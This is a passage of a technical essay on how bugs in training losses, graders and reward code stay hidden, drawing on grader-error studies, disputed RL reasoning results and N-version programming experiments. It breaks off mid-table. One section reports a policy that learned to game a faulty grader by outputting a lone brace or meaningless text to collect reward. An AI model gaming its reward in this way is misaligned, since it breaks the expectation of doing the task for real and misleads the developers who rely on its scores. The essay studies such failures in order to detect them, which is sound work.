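Leaving out the shift of the text also trains a language model on the wrong target. At each position, the model should predict the token after the one it has just read. Without the shift, the target is the token it has just read, which it can predict by copying.

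The loss soon falls almost to zero, even on the validation set if the same code prepares that data. A loss of 0.01 would mean the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 99%. Nobody can predict ordinary prose that well, so an experienced developer would suspect a leak, but someone new to the task might think the model had trained well.

The error is in the choice of targets, so recomputing the loss from saved probabilities would not expose it. The model did give the recorded targets a probability of 99%. Generated text would expose the error, because a model that has learned only to copy will repeat the last word of the prompt over and over. A second program that prepared its own targets from the original text would also compute a very high loss.

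A clipped loss is harder to notice. Suppose a programmer means to clip the gradient but clips the loss by mistake, replacing every value above 5 with 5. A small change in the weights no longer changes the loss on those examples, so their gradient is zero and the model learns nothing directly from them. These are the examples it predicts worst, since a loss above 5 means it gave the correct answer a probability below about 0.7%.

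A chart of the clipped loss barely shows that clipping is happening. Suppose 990 examples have a loss of 0.1 and ten have a loss of 8. The true mean is 0.179, but clipping each loss at 5 lowers the mean to 0.149. If the program logs the clipped value, the curve is lower and smoother than it should be, and both differences look like improvements. Recomputing the loss from saved probabilities would give 0.179 and expose the fault. Accuracy is computed without the clipped loss, but it would only show that ten answers in 1,000 were still wrong, which a developer might expect from hard examples.

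How quickly the bug is noticed depends on the clipping limit. With ten classes, an untrained model has a loss of about 2.3 on every example. If the programmer had clipped the loss at 2, every gradient would be zero and the loss would stay at exactly 2 from the first step, so somebody would notice the bug within minutes. The limit of 5 lets training start normally, so the bug stays in place for the whole run.

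### Reward code that could read the model's reasoning

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) discloses that a technical error let reward code see a model's written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes, all in three areas of its training tasks. The account of the error does not explain how the company found it, and the company is uncertain how much the error affected the final model's reasoning.

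### How common hidden cases are

| Case | Position of the fault | What the log showed | What exposed it | Would recomputation catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's reversed reward | Unclear | Not reported | The authors noticed after training; method not reported | Yes, from the text, with people or a sound second scorer |
| Wrong denominator | Before the branch point | A plausible loss, often too high | Comparison of two settings | Yes, if it divides by all tokens |
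| Text shifted twice | Before the branch point | A fairly smooth loss | Reading the code | Yes, if it prepares its own targets |
| Loss inflated in Transformers 4.46.1 | Unclear | A loss several times too high | Comparison with a run without accumulation | Yes |
| Part of the gradient left unscaled | Objective's side | The correct loss | Not reported | No, the gradient needs checking |
| Gradient divided by 65,536 | Objective's side | The correct loss | Not reported; its title points to the gradient norm | No, the gradient needs checking |
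| Keras accuracy formula | Metric's side | An accuracy far too high | An implausible starting value would | Yes |
| Leaked target (invented run) | Before the branch point | A loss near zero | Generated text would | Only with new targets or generated text |
| Clipped loss (invented run) | Before the branch point | A loss slightly too low | Unclipped losses would | Yes |
| Reward code with access to reasoning | In the reward code's input | Not reported | Not reported | Possibly, if the second scorer sees only the answer |

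These cases cannot show how often a shared metric hides a bug, because people can only report bugs they have found. The 88 silent errors that Jiang and colleagues collected have the same limitation.

A random sample of finished training runs would give a better estimate. Developers would have to save each run's raw outputs, token probabilities and original data, and other people would recompute the metrics without knowing which runs had looked suspicious. If they checked 300 runs and found no hidden fault, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of runs contain a fault that their check can detect. They would need to count sound runs, which bug reports never include, as carefully as faulty ones.

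Researchers could also plant reversed signs, wrong denominators and leaked targets at different points in working programs, then ask developers to monitor the runs with their usual charts. If the developers found 60% of the planted faults, and the same team found 30 real faults in a year, it probably had about 50 real faults and missed 20. This estimate depends on how closely the planted faults resemble real ones, and developers who know about the experiment will look at their charts more closely than usual.

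Researchers could get part of the answer with less work from the history of existing code. For each corrected bug in an objective, they could record when it entered the program, when somebody found it, and whether the first clue came from a chart, a comparison between runs, the model's outputs or the code. Counting the first clues would show which kinds of evidence have helped developers find bugs, and the dates would show how long those bugs survived. Both results would leave out bugs that are still in the code.

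## Whether validation by the same grader is an independent check

A developer who doubts a rising reward curve usually checks validation accuracy next. If the training grader also computes that score, validation uses new data but the same grading code. Most of the faults that new data can expose are different from those that new grading code can expose.

### New data and new code

Validation with the same grader can reveal memorisation, but not a mistake that the grader repeats on new problems. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to its 1,000 training problems. Its training reward is close to 1, but it does no better than before on 500 new problems. A second grader would not reveal the memorisation, because the memorised answers are correct. Suppose instead that the grader marks every answer containing a comma as wrong. It makes the same mistake on new problems, so testing on them doesn't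 reveal the fault. A separately written grader would reveal it by scoring those answers differently.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, on a single problem. Accuracy on that problem levelled off before step 100, but average accuracy on six sets of test problems rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540, so in this extreme case only new data were informative. Late in training, the model's reasoning on the training problem turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct solution, while its answers to test problems stayed readable.

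A model may also have seen held-out problems before the training run, since language models first learn from huge amounts of web text that may include published test problems and their solutions. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites a study that found substantial contamination of this kind in Qwen's mathematics models on MATH-500, a popular set of 500 competition problems. When a held-out set has leaked this way, a model can answer correctly by recalling solutions instead of reasoning, whichever grader scores the answers.

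Testing on problems written after the model's training data can show how much of a gain carries over to new problems, even when the same program grades them. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested models on 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and others from 2025, using the same grading program for both years. Oat-Zero, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained by reinforcement learning, scored 28.0% on the 2024 problems, against 20.7% for its starting model. On the 2025 problems, Oat-Zero scored 8.8% and its starting model 8.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues see this as overfitting, though the 2025 problems were also harder.

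### From a written answer to a 0 or a 1

Many graders work like the mathematics grader described earlier, except that the prompt asks the model to put its final answer in a box, formatting that is easy to search for. A parser extracts the contents of the box, and a comparison function tidies the text and checks it against the reference answer. The grader returns 0 both when the answers do not match and when the parser finds no box.

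Cai and colleagues give an example of an error in comparing a model's answer with the reference. Each of seven islands has treasure with probability 1/5, and the model has to find the probability that exactly four do. The reference answer is 448/15,625. The model answered 0.028672, which is exactly equal, but the rule-based grader returned 0 because the answer was not written as a fraction.

Errors like this do the most damage to a metric when the model can learn to avoid them. Suppose the parser reads only boxed answers. The starting model solves 60% of problems and boxes half of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. Training then teaches it to box every answer and teaches it no mathematics:

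| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 60% | 60% |
| Answers in a box | 50% | 100% |
| Training reward | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Validation accuracy, same grader | 30% | 60% |
| Validation accuracy, grader that reads any format | 60% | 60% |

Validation accuracy doubles on problems the model wasn't trained on, because the habit of boxing answers carries over to them. The habit has some value, since other programs may need to find the answer. But a prompt with a few worked examples might have produced it without any training.

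A grader that is merely too strict does not have this effect. If it never accepts a wrong answer, the earlier formula for the logged mean shrinks to p(1 − ρ₁), where p is the share of correct answers and ρ₁ the share of those that the grader rejects. If training changes these shares by Δp and Δρ₁, the logged accuracy changes by

(1 − ρ₁)Δp − (p + Δp)Δρ₁

A constant error rate understates progress. If the grader rejects 14% of correct answers throughout training, the last term is zero and a real gain of 10 points appears as 8.6. An error rate that falls during training exaggerates progress. In the boxing example, Δp is zero and Δρ₁ is −0.5, so the whole logged gain of 30 points comes from the last term.

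### How often graders are wrong

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used rule-based graders on answers from a strong open model in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They treated the verdicts of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, as correct, and these agreed closely with the verdicts of two people on 1,000 examples. More than 99% of the answers the graders accepted were correct, but the graders accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on a harder set of problems.

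Cai and colleagues compared a rule-based grader with a language model grader on the same 500 answers. The rule-based grader rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so the accuracy it measured would be 10.4 points too low. The language model rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, so the accuracy it measured would be 17.4 points too high. The two measurements would differ by almost 28 points.

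Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined only rejected answers. Of 226,000 answers that a rule-based grader had marked wrong, two language models agreed that 87,000, or 38.5%, were correct. The team read 200 of these and found that the models had misjudged one. The abstract presents 38.5% as a share of all answers, which overstates the grader's error rate. In training runs on difficult problems, about 20% of all answers were correct but rejected. Early in training, the grader marked every answer wrong for 50% of the prompts, while the language models did so for 35%. The policy should have learned from the 15% of prompts that make up the difference, but it could not because the grader scored every answer 0.

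In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested graders without using judges. She rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so every rejection was certainly an error. Four grader configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two of them were settings of the same library, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the answers. With the library's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. These percentages are not error rates for actual training runs, because Xin ran no training and real models write these variants less often than her program did.

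One of the four graders also accepted wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it rejected 9,001 when the answer was 9,000 but accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000. Held-out data could expose this fault even if the same code grades it. If many training problems have answers above 10,000 and no validation problem does, a policy that starts getting the last digit wrong will gain reward in training but not in validation. New data can reveal a grader's mistake if the mistake affects the two sets unequally, which is unlikely when the sets are a random split of one dataset.

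### A separate grader during training

Huang and colleagues also trained a policy against a faulty grader, which combined rules with a small language model that rechecked rejected answers. They had fine-tuned this model for the task, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers. At each checkpoint, they had the policy answer 1,000 training problems and compared the training grader's average score with GPT-4o's.

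The two scores stayed close for about 450 iterations. Then the training reward surged, and GPT-4o's score later fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a single symbol such as "{", or a long stretch of meaningless text, which the small model accepted. GPT-4o's score exposed this fault on the training problems, without new data. Validation scores from the training grader would probably have risen too, because an opening brace works equally well on problems the policy has never seen.

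In another run, the second check was done by a model that gives only a verdict, without first writing out its reasoning. Its score differed from GPT-4o's by less than 0.004 throughout. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of grader where a language model is needed.

A grader can also inflate the reward without harming the policy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, lists a programming experiment in which lenient unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while held-out accuracy differed by only 0.20. The policy was about as good as it would have been with stricter tests, but its training reward made it look better.

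### Published gains under another evaluation

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that several celebrated results rested on starting scores that were too low. They examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models. Without rerunning the models, they compared each paper's score for the model before reinforcement learning with the score in the model's official release or in the standardised tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers reported a much lower starting score, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than a properly evaluated untrained one.

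One of the seven papers was by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random and still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500. Another was the work by Wang and colleagues on a single training problem. The starting scores make a large difference to both:

| MATH-500 result | Start, as reported | Start, standardised | After training, as reported | Reported gain | Gain over standardised start |
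|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards, 7B model | about 49 | 64.3 | about 70 | 21 | about 6 |
| Correct rewards, 7B model | about 49 | 64.3 | about 78 | 29 | about 14 |
| One training problem, 1.5B model | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 21.9 |

The last column may mislead because it shows the difference between scores from two evaluation programs. If the standardised program gives higher scores overall, it might add 15 points to the trained models' scores too, and the gains would be as large as reported.

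There is some indirect evidence against this. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three other models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, which scored between 76.5% and 79.4%. Shao and colleagues report a similar score, 78%, for correct rewards under their own program. If Hochlehnert and colleagues' program added 15 points to every score, the three models would have scored around 93%. The extra points seem to go mainly to the untrained model, as one would expect if training had partly taught the answer format. But the comparison only suggests this, because the models came from different training runs. Confirming it would require evaluating the starting and trained models from one paper with a single program.

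The two critical studies are also not fully independent of each other. Ameya Prabhu is an author of both, and Chandak and colleagues take some of their standardised scores from Hochlehnert and colleagues.

### Gains that shrank and gains that survived

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran published models themselves, with one evaluation program, standardised hardware and suitable prompts for each model. They averaged over ten random seeds on the small AIME sets and three on MATH-500. Some of the results, in percent, were:

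| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (start) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (start) | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7 | 10.7 | 76.9 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (start) | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 |

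The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but these disappeared. STILL-3's 6-point lead on AIME 2024 amounts to about two problems out of 30. It gained at most 1.7 points on the other five tests, and Hochlehnert and colleagues do not count its improvement as significant. DeepScaleR's gains held up.

Gains were larger for models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Oat-Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo kept gains of 12 to 15 points on MATH-500, and Open Reasoner Zero improved on every test. So reinforcement learning did raise scores under an outside evaluation. Some of these gains may still come from learning the answer format, because the standardised program also needs an answer its parser can recognise.

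### What the criticised teams say

Wang and colleagues accept part of the criticism. In their revised paper, they attribute much of the improvement to format fixing, both for some single training problems and for the full training set, but they maintain that certain problems, including the one in their main experiment, produce gains beyond that. In another of their experiments, training with a term that only encourages varied output, and no reward for correct answers, raised the 1.5B model's MATH-500 score by 27.4 points, which is hard to explain as new mathematical knowledge.

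*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that a meaningless prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the model's default prompt, without any training. This result fits the criticism well. The page also links to the team's trained models, so others can test them alongside the starting model.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes its gains to the models' existing tendencies rather than to a bad parser. Its conference summary says that Qwen's mathematics models already tend to reason in a particular style associated with better answers, and that training makes this style more common. The longer paper identifies the style as reasoning in program code that the model never runs. On this account, the scores really improve, but the model learns no new skill. The summary advises researchers to interpret large gains carefully and to test several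 families of models.

### Grader errors and other causes

Not every gap between two evaluations is a grader's fault. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied one setting at a time and found large effects from several that do not involve grading:

| What they varied | Largest effect reported |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 15 points |
| Temperature (how random the sampling is) | 15 points |
| Top-p (how many unlikely tokens sampling excludes) | 8 points |
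| Computer hardware | 8 points |

One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so two or three lucky answers can make a method look successful. In a test of two models with two evaluation programs, one model scored 26.6% with both, but the second scored 22.2% with one program and 17.7% with the other. That gap can't be attributed to parser error alone, because evaluation programs also differ in their prompts and in how they run the model. According to a figure cited by Gupta and Joshi, the choice of answer extraction alone can change scores on the MATH problems by up to 10 points.

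Saved outputs let developers separate these causes. If they score the same text with two graders, the seed, temperature and hardware cannot contribute to any difference in scores. If they keep the grader and generate new answers with another seed, any difference is due to sampling. Chandak and colleagues could do neither because they had only published averages to work with, so the possible causes they list include prompts, temperature and output limits as well as parsers.

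### Good validation scores under a random reward

Even with a perfect validation grader, a broken training reward can go undetected. Shao and colleagues raised a model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones. By these figures, only 7.7 of the 29.1 points depended on the reward being correct, so a developer whose training grader returned random rewards by mistake would still have seen most of the improvement.

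Researchers disagree about the reason. Shao and colleagues point to the style of reasoning described above, while *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the effect to contamination of the test problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* cites experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes made a model worse. The effect often does not appear in other model families such as Llama and OLMo.

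Whatever the cause, developers can measure the effect by training a second copy of the model with a random reward, a control that Spurious Rewards recommends. If both copies improve by 20 points, the rising validation score gives almost no information about the real reward. This takes a lot of compute for a large model, but a short run on a smaller model from the same family may be enough to reveal the problem.

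### A ratio that starts at 1

Diagnostics that don't use a grader can also compare a quantity with itself. Many systems write answers with a generation engine and compute gradients with a separate training engine. Methods such as PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, check how far the policy has moved since it wrote a batch of answers by dividing each token's new probability by its old one. They limit the update when this ratio gets too far from 1.

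Some systems recompute the old probability with the training engine. Before the first update, both numbers in the ratio then come from the same code and the same weights, so the ratio is 1 even if the generation engine used a very different probability. Suppose the generation engine gave a token a probability of 0.20, while the training engine gives it 0.30 before an update and 0.33 afterwards:

| Ratio | Before the update | After the update |
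|---|---|---|
| Training engine to training engine | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Training engine to generation engine | 1.50 | 1.65 |

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* splits the full ratio, here 1.65, into the product of an update ratio, 1.10, and a mismatch ratio, 1.50. PPO's limit applies only to the update ratio, so a developer can see that ratio stay near 1 for a whole run and not notice the mismatch.

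Yao, Liu and colleagues loaded the same weights into two engines and compared the probabilities token by token (*Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*, August 2025). For certain tokens, one engine gave a probability of 1 and the other 0. Their method assumes that the policy being updated also generated the answers, which is no longer true when the probabilities differ like this.

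Yao and colleagues also found that vLLM, a popular generation engine, did not directly return the probabilities it had used for sampling. Sampling settings can change a token's probability considerably. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, a temperature of 0.5 squares and rescales them to about 0.84 and 0.16. Returning 0.70 for a token drawn with probability 0.84 would make the comparison inaccurate, so they changed vLLM to return the actual values.

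### Finding and measuring the mismatch

The Chinese company MiniMax had run into such a fault earlier that year with its large reasoning model, MiniMax-M1. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the reward would not grow. The team compared the probabilities that the training and generation code gave to the same tokens, found that they clearly differed, and checked the model layer by layer. Most of the error came from the output layer, where some values were very large. Computing this layer in 32-bit precision brought the two sets of probabilities into agreement, and the reward began to rise.

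In this case the reward curve showed that something was wrong, but only the comparison between engines led to the cause. The correlation between the two sets of probabilities was already above 0.9 before the repair, so a fairly high correlation does not rule out a harmful mismatch.

Small differences in rounding can make two engines get different results from the same calculation. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, can represent 1 and 1.0078125 but nothing in between. If one engine rounds 1.003 to BF16 before subtracting 1, it gets 0, while an engine that keeps the more precise value gets 0.003. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) calls this a rounding-location mismatch. It can arise when one engine merges two operations and the other stores the intermediate result.

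Such differences can compound over a long answer, because the probability of the whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the training engine gives every token a probability just 0.1% higher, the ratio for an answer of 2,000 tokens is 1.001²⁰⁰⁰, or about 7.4. Errors in both directions partly cancel, but the mismatch still tends to grow with length. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) measured the ratio for whole answers and found that the mismatch was about 24 times smaller with FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16.

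By late August 2025, Yao and colleagues had listed verl, slime, OAT, SkyRL and OpenRLHF among the libraries that had adopted their correction, the capped ratio described earlier. A library needs both engines' probabilities to apply the correction, so it can log the ratio with almost no extra computation. This gives developers a diagnostic that is not guaranteed to start at 1, and they can compute it for whole answers as well as single tokens.

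### Rescoring saved outputs from many runs

The evidence on graders so far consists of error rates on fixed sets of answers, a few closely watched training runs, and comparisons between published averages. None of it shows how much of a typical reported gain depends on the grader. Researchers could measure this by rescoring saved outputs from many runs with a different grader.

This would be a narrower version of the earlier proposal to check a random sample of training runs. Researchers could take, for example, every paper on reinforcement learning for mathematics at one conference. For each run, they would need the starting and trained models' answers to the same problems, with the same prompts and sampling settings. The paper's own grader and at least two separately written graders would score every answer, and people would judge a random sample of the answers on which the graders disagreed,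 without knowing which model wrote them. The result for each run would be the gain under the paper's own grader minus the gain under the separate graders.

A moderate number of problems would do. Suppose a paper's grader wrongly rejects 10% of the starting model's answers and 5% of the trained model's, and a separate grader gets all of them right. The paper's grader then exaggerates the gain by 5 points. With 500 problems, and treating the answers as independent, the standard error of that figure is

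√((0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95)/500)

or about 1.7 points, so the exaggeration would stand out clearly even in a single run.

If the difference stayed within a point or two in nearly every run, developers could rely on validation by the training grader to estimate gains in mathematics. If it were large only for starting models that often ignore the answer format, developers would need a second grader most for those models. Some of this work could begin now, since Hochlehnert and colleagues have released the outputs of the models they tested. Work on many other papers would have to wait until their authors publish the individual answers, as Chandak and colleagues have asked them to do.

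## How independent a second implementation can be

A second scorer exposes a fault only if it scores some outputs differently from the first. If two programmers misunderstand the task in the same way, their scorers will give the same wrong scores, and the developers will find the agreement reassuring.

Engineers have studied this problem because of N-version programming, a method for critical systems such as aircraft controls. Several people write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority result. The method's expected reliability depends on the versions failing independently, meaning that one version's failure on an input does not make another's more likely. Two versions that each fail on one input in 1,000 would then fail together on one in a million.

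### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The decision depends on 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it.

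The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output values differed from those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

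The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times:

| Programs that failed on the same test | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

To see what independence predicts, let p_i be the share of tests on which program i fails. The chance that no program fails on a given test is then

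P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

The chance of two or more failures on a test is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₁ is the chance of exactly one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the expected number of such tests if failures were independent, about a tenth of the actual 1,255. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, since (1,255 − 127)/√127 ≈ 100. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

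About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not when a program rounds. Angles of 0.001 and 0.002 radians, for example, both have a cosine of 1.00000 to five decimal places. Others handled only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a line, 0 and 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to a poor grasp of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification.

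Slips such as a wrong array index also occurred, but Knight and Leveson class them as unrelated. They suggest that testing may remove slips more easily and leave the common misconceptions. The same distinction probably applies to training code. A second programmer is unlikely to flip the same sign by accident, but could easily make the same mistake of averaging each small batch and then averaging the results, because that looks reasonable.

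### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after first presenting the results.

The critics said that 200 tests were far too few and that students had written the programs casually. Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 tests were only an entrance check, since the students had already done their own testing. The students' programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, a lower rate than in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates.

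The critics also said that their own experiments, with stricter development rules, had produced few identical faults. But they had counted faults without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when the faults differ. A NASA experiment with 20 programs tested this, using a method close to the one the critics recommended and with one of the critics taking part. It also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

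The reply is convincing because Knight and Leveson claimed only that the versions of this one program did not fail independently. They concede that every university experiment, including theirs, was limited. The versions averaged 554 lines, and the results do not show how strongly failures would coincide in other programs.

Knight and Leveson counted two programs as failing together even if their wrong outputs differed. A voter gets no correct majority in that case, but a developer who compares the outputs would see the difference. The 1,255 tests with joint failures are therefore an upper limit on what comparing programs could have missed. When the only possible scores are 0 and 1, however, two scorers that are both wrong about an answer must give it the same score, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

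### Why separate programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how people who never communicate can still produce programs that fail together. Let d(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen developer's program fails on input x. Two developers who work separately both fail on that input with probability d(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

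E[d²] = (E[d])² + Var(d)

The first term on the right is how often programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so programs fail together more often than this, even if each developer works alone.

Suppose d, the probability that a program fails on a given input, is 0.5 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.005² = 0.000025 of inputs. They actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025 of inputs, a hundred times as many, because when one program fails, the other fails half the time.

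The formula describes an average over many pairs of developers. A particular pair's programs may fail together much less often, and two programs whose faults affect different inputs never fail together.

The useful measure for a second scorer is the chance that it repeats a failure of the first. This is E[d²]/E[d], where d is the fraction of programs that fail on a given input. It can be small even when programs fail together far more often than independence predicts. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and each of the others causes at most 10% of programs to fail. Two programs then fail together about 145 times as often as independence predicts, and keeping a majority vote's failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 versions instead of five. Yet the second program repeats only about 3% of the first one's failures, so comparing their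 outputs would reveal the other 97%.

Knight and Leveson's tables allow the same calculation for real programs. The 27 versions failed 18,962 times in total, and there were 4,550 cases of one program failing together with another, counting every pair. Each case involves two programs, and each failure could have coincided with a failure in any of 26 others, so the share repeated is

2 × 4,550 / (18,962 × 26)

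or about 1.8%. A second program chosen at random would have been right on 98% of the tests that the first got wrong. This average hides large differences, partly because a single program produced half of all failures. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of those tests.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs. A second scorer can be useful with far less reliability.

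During training, the policy moves towards whatever the training grader overrates, so the grader's inputs are not a random sample. Suppose the grader has 50 faults that a policy could exploit, and the second scorer shares one of them. Comparing the two may lead developers to repair the other 49, but the policy can still learn to exploit the shared fault, so catching 98% of the faults does not mean that 98% of runs will be sound.

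### Two programs in practice

Some safety systems compare two programs instead of taking a vote. Knight and Leveson describe the control system for the Airbus A310's wing slats and flaps, which disconnects if its two programs differ by more than a set amount. On the railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red when two programs disagreed. Both systems have a safe response to a disagreement. A training run usually has one too, because developers can pause it.

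Clinical-trial statisticians use a similar method called double programming, in which a second programmer recomputes results from the written specification and compares them with the first programmer's. Both programmers work from the same specification and trial data, so an error in either can affect both results.

Knight and Leveson's students kept work logs, which give a rough idea of how long a second program takes to write. They spent an average of 5.4 hours reading the specification, 15.7 on design and 26.6 on debugging, or about 48 hours in all. If time scales with length, a fifty-line scorer would take four or five hours.

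Some engineers had hoped to save time by testing two versions of a program on many inputs and assuming an output was right whenever the versions agreed, without working out the correct outputs. Knight and Leveson point out that two earlier experiments did this and so could have missed errors the versions shared. Developers who use a second scorer without reference cases would make the same assumption.

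### Programs written by coding agents

Writing a second implementation now takes much less effort with language models. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct code. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which produced one program. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those 48 never failed in a million tests.

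The other 21 often failed together. Two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The main fault was in conditions that check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle may contain them. For example, the points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5.

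Ron and colleagues' analysis of the faults only partly supports the claim in their introduction that most of the errors came from weaknesses in the specification. Ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle caused some failures, but the far more common circle mistake came from wrong geometry rather than the specification.

Using a different agent system gave little protection. Two faulty programs failed on exactly the same tests in 34 of 52 pairs from the same system and in 87 of 158 pairs from different systems. These figures imply that a faulty program failed on exactly the same tests as about a quarter of the 47 programs it could have been paired with. More than half of the 47 had no failures and would have exposed it. A second and third version were still worth having, because voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

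### Do different models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence on shared errors, from multiple-choice questions. It compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

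Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. A developer who replaces two weak models with two strong ones will probably get fewer errors, but the two models may share a larger fraction of them. The study also found that a model acting as judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too.

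In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the models disagreed in useful ways, but voting did not reliably identify which model to follow. A developer comparing two scorers has the advantage that a person can read the output to settle each disagreement.

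These questions have a few fixed options, while code can go wrong in many more ways. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analysed 86,726 errors in code from seven models and found that error patterns differed substantially between them. But it counted only errors that stopped a program from compiling or running, which would be noticed at once in a scorer. The danger for a training run is a scorer that runs and returns wrong scores. The experiment by Ron and colleagues is more relevant here, although it covers only one program.

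### When a model tests code that it has read

Seeing a mistake can also lead a model to repeat it. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, asked language models to write tests for 318 Java methods with real bugs. A test endorses the bug if the buggy code passes and the repaired code fails, and exposes the bug if the reverse is true.

One of the bugs was in a Java method that should return "true" if two pieces of text contain the same characters. The buggy version returned "false" when the two texts were different types of object. A model that had read this code wrote a test requiring "false" in that case.

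Zhao and colleagues varied what the models could read. Averaged over 13 model settings, the results were:

| What the model could read | Tests that endorse the bug | Tests that expose it | Methods whose bug at least one test exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired code | 0.46% | 8.51% | Not reported |
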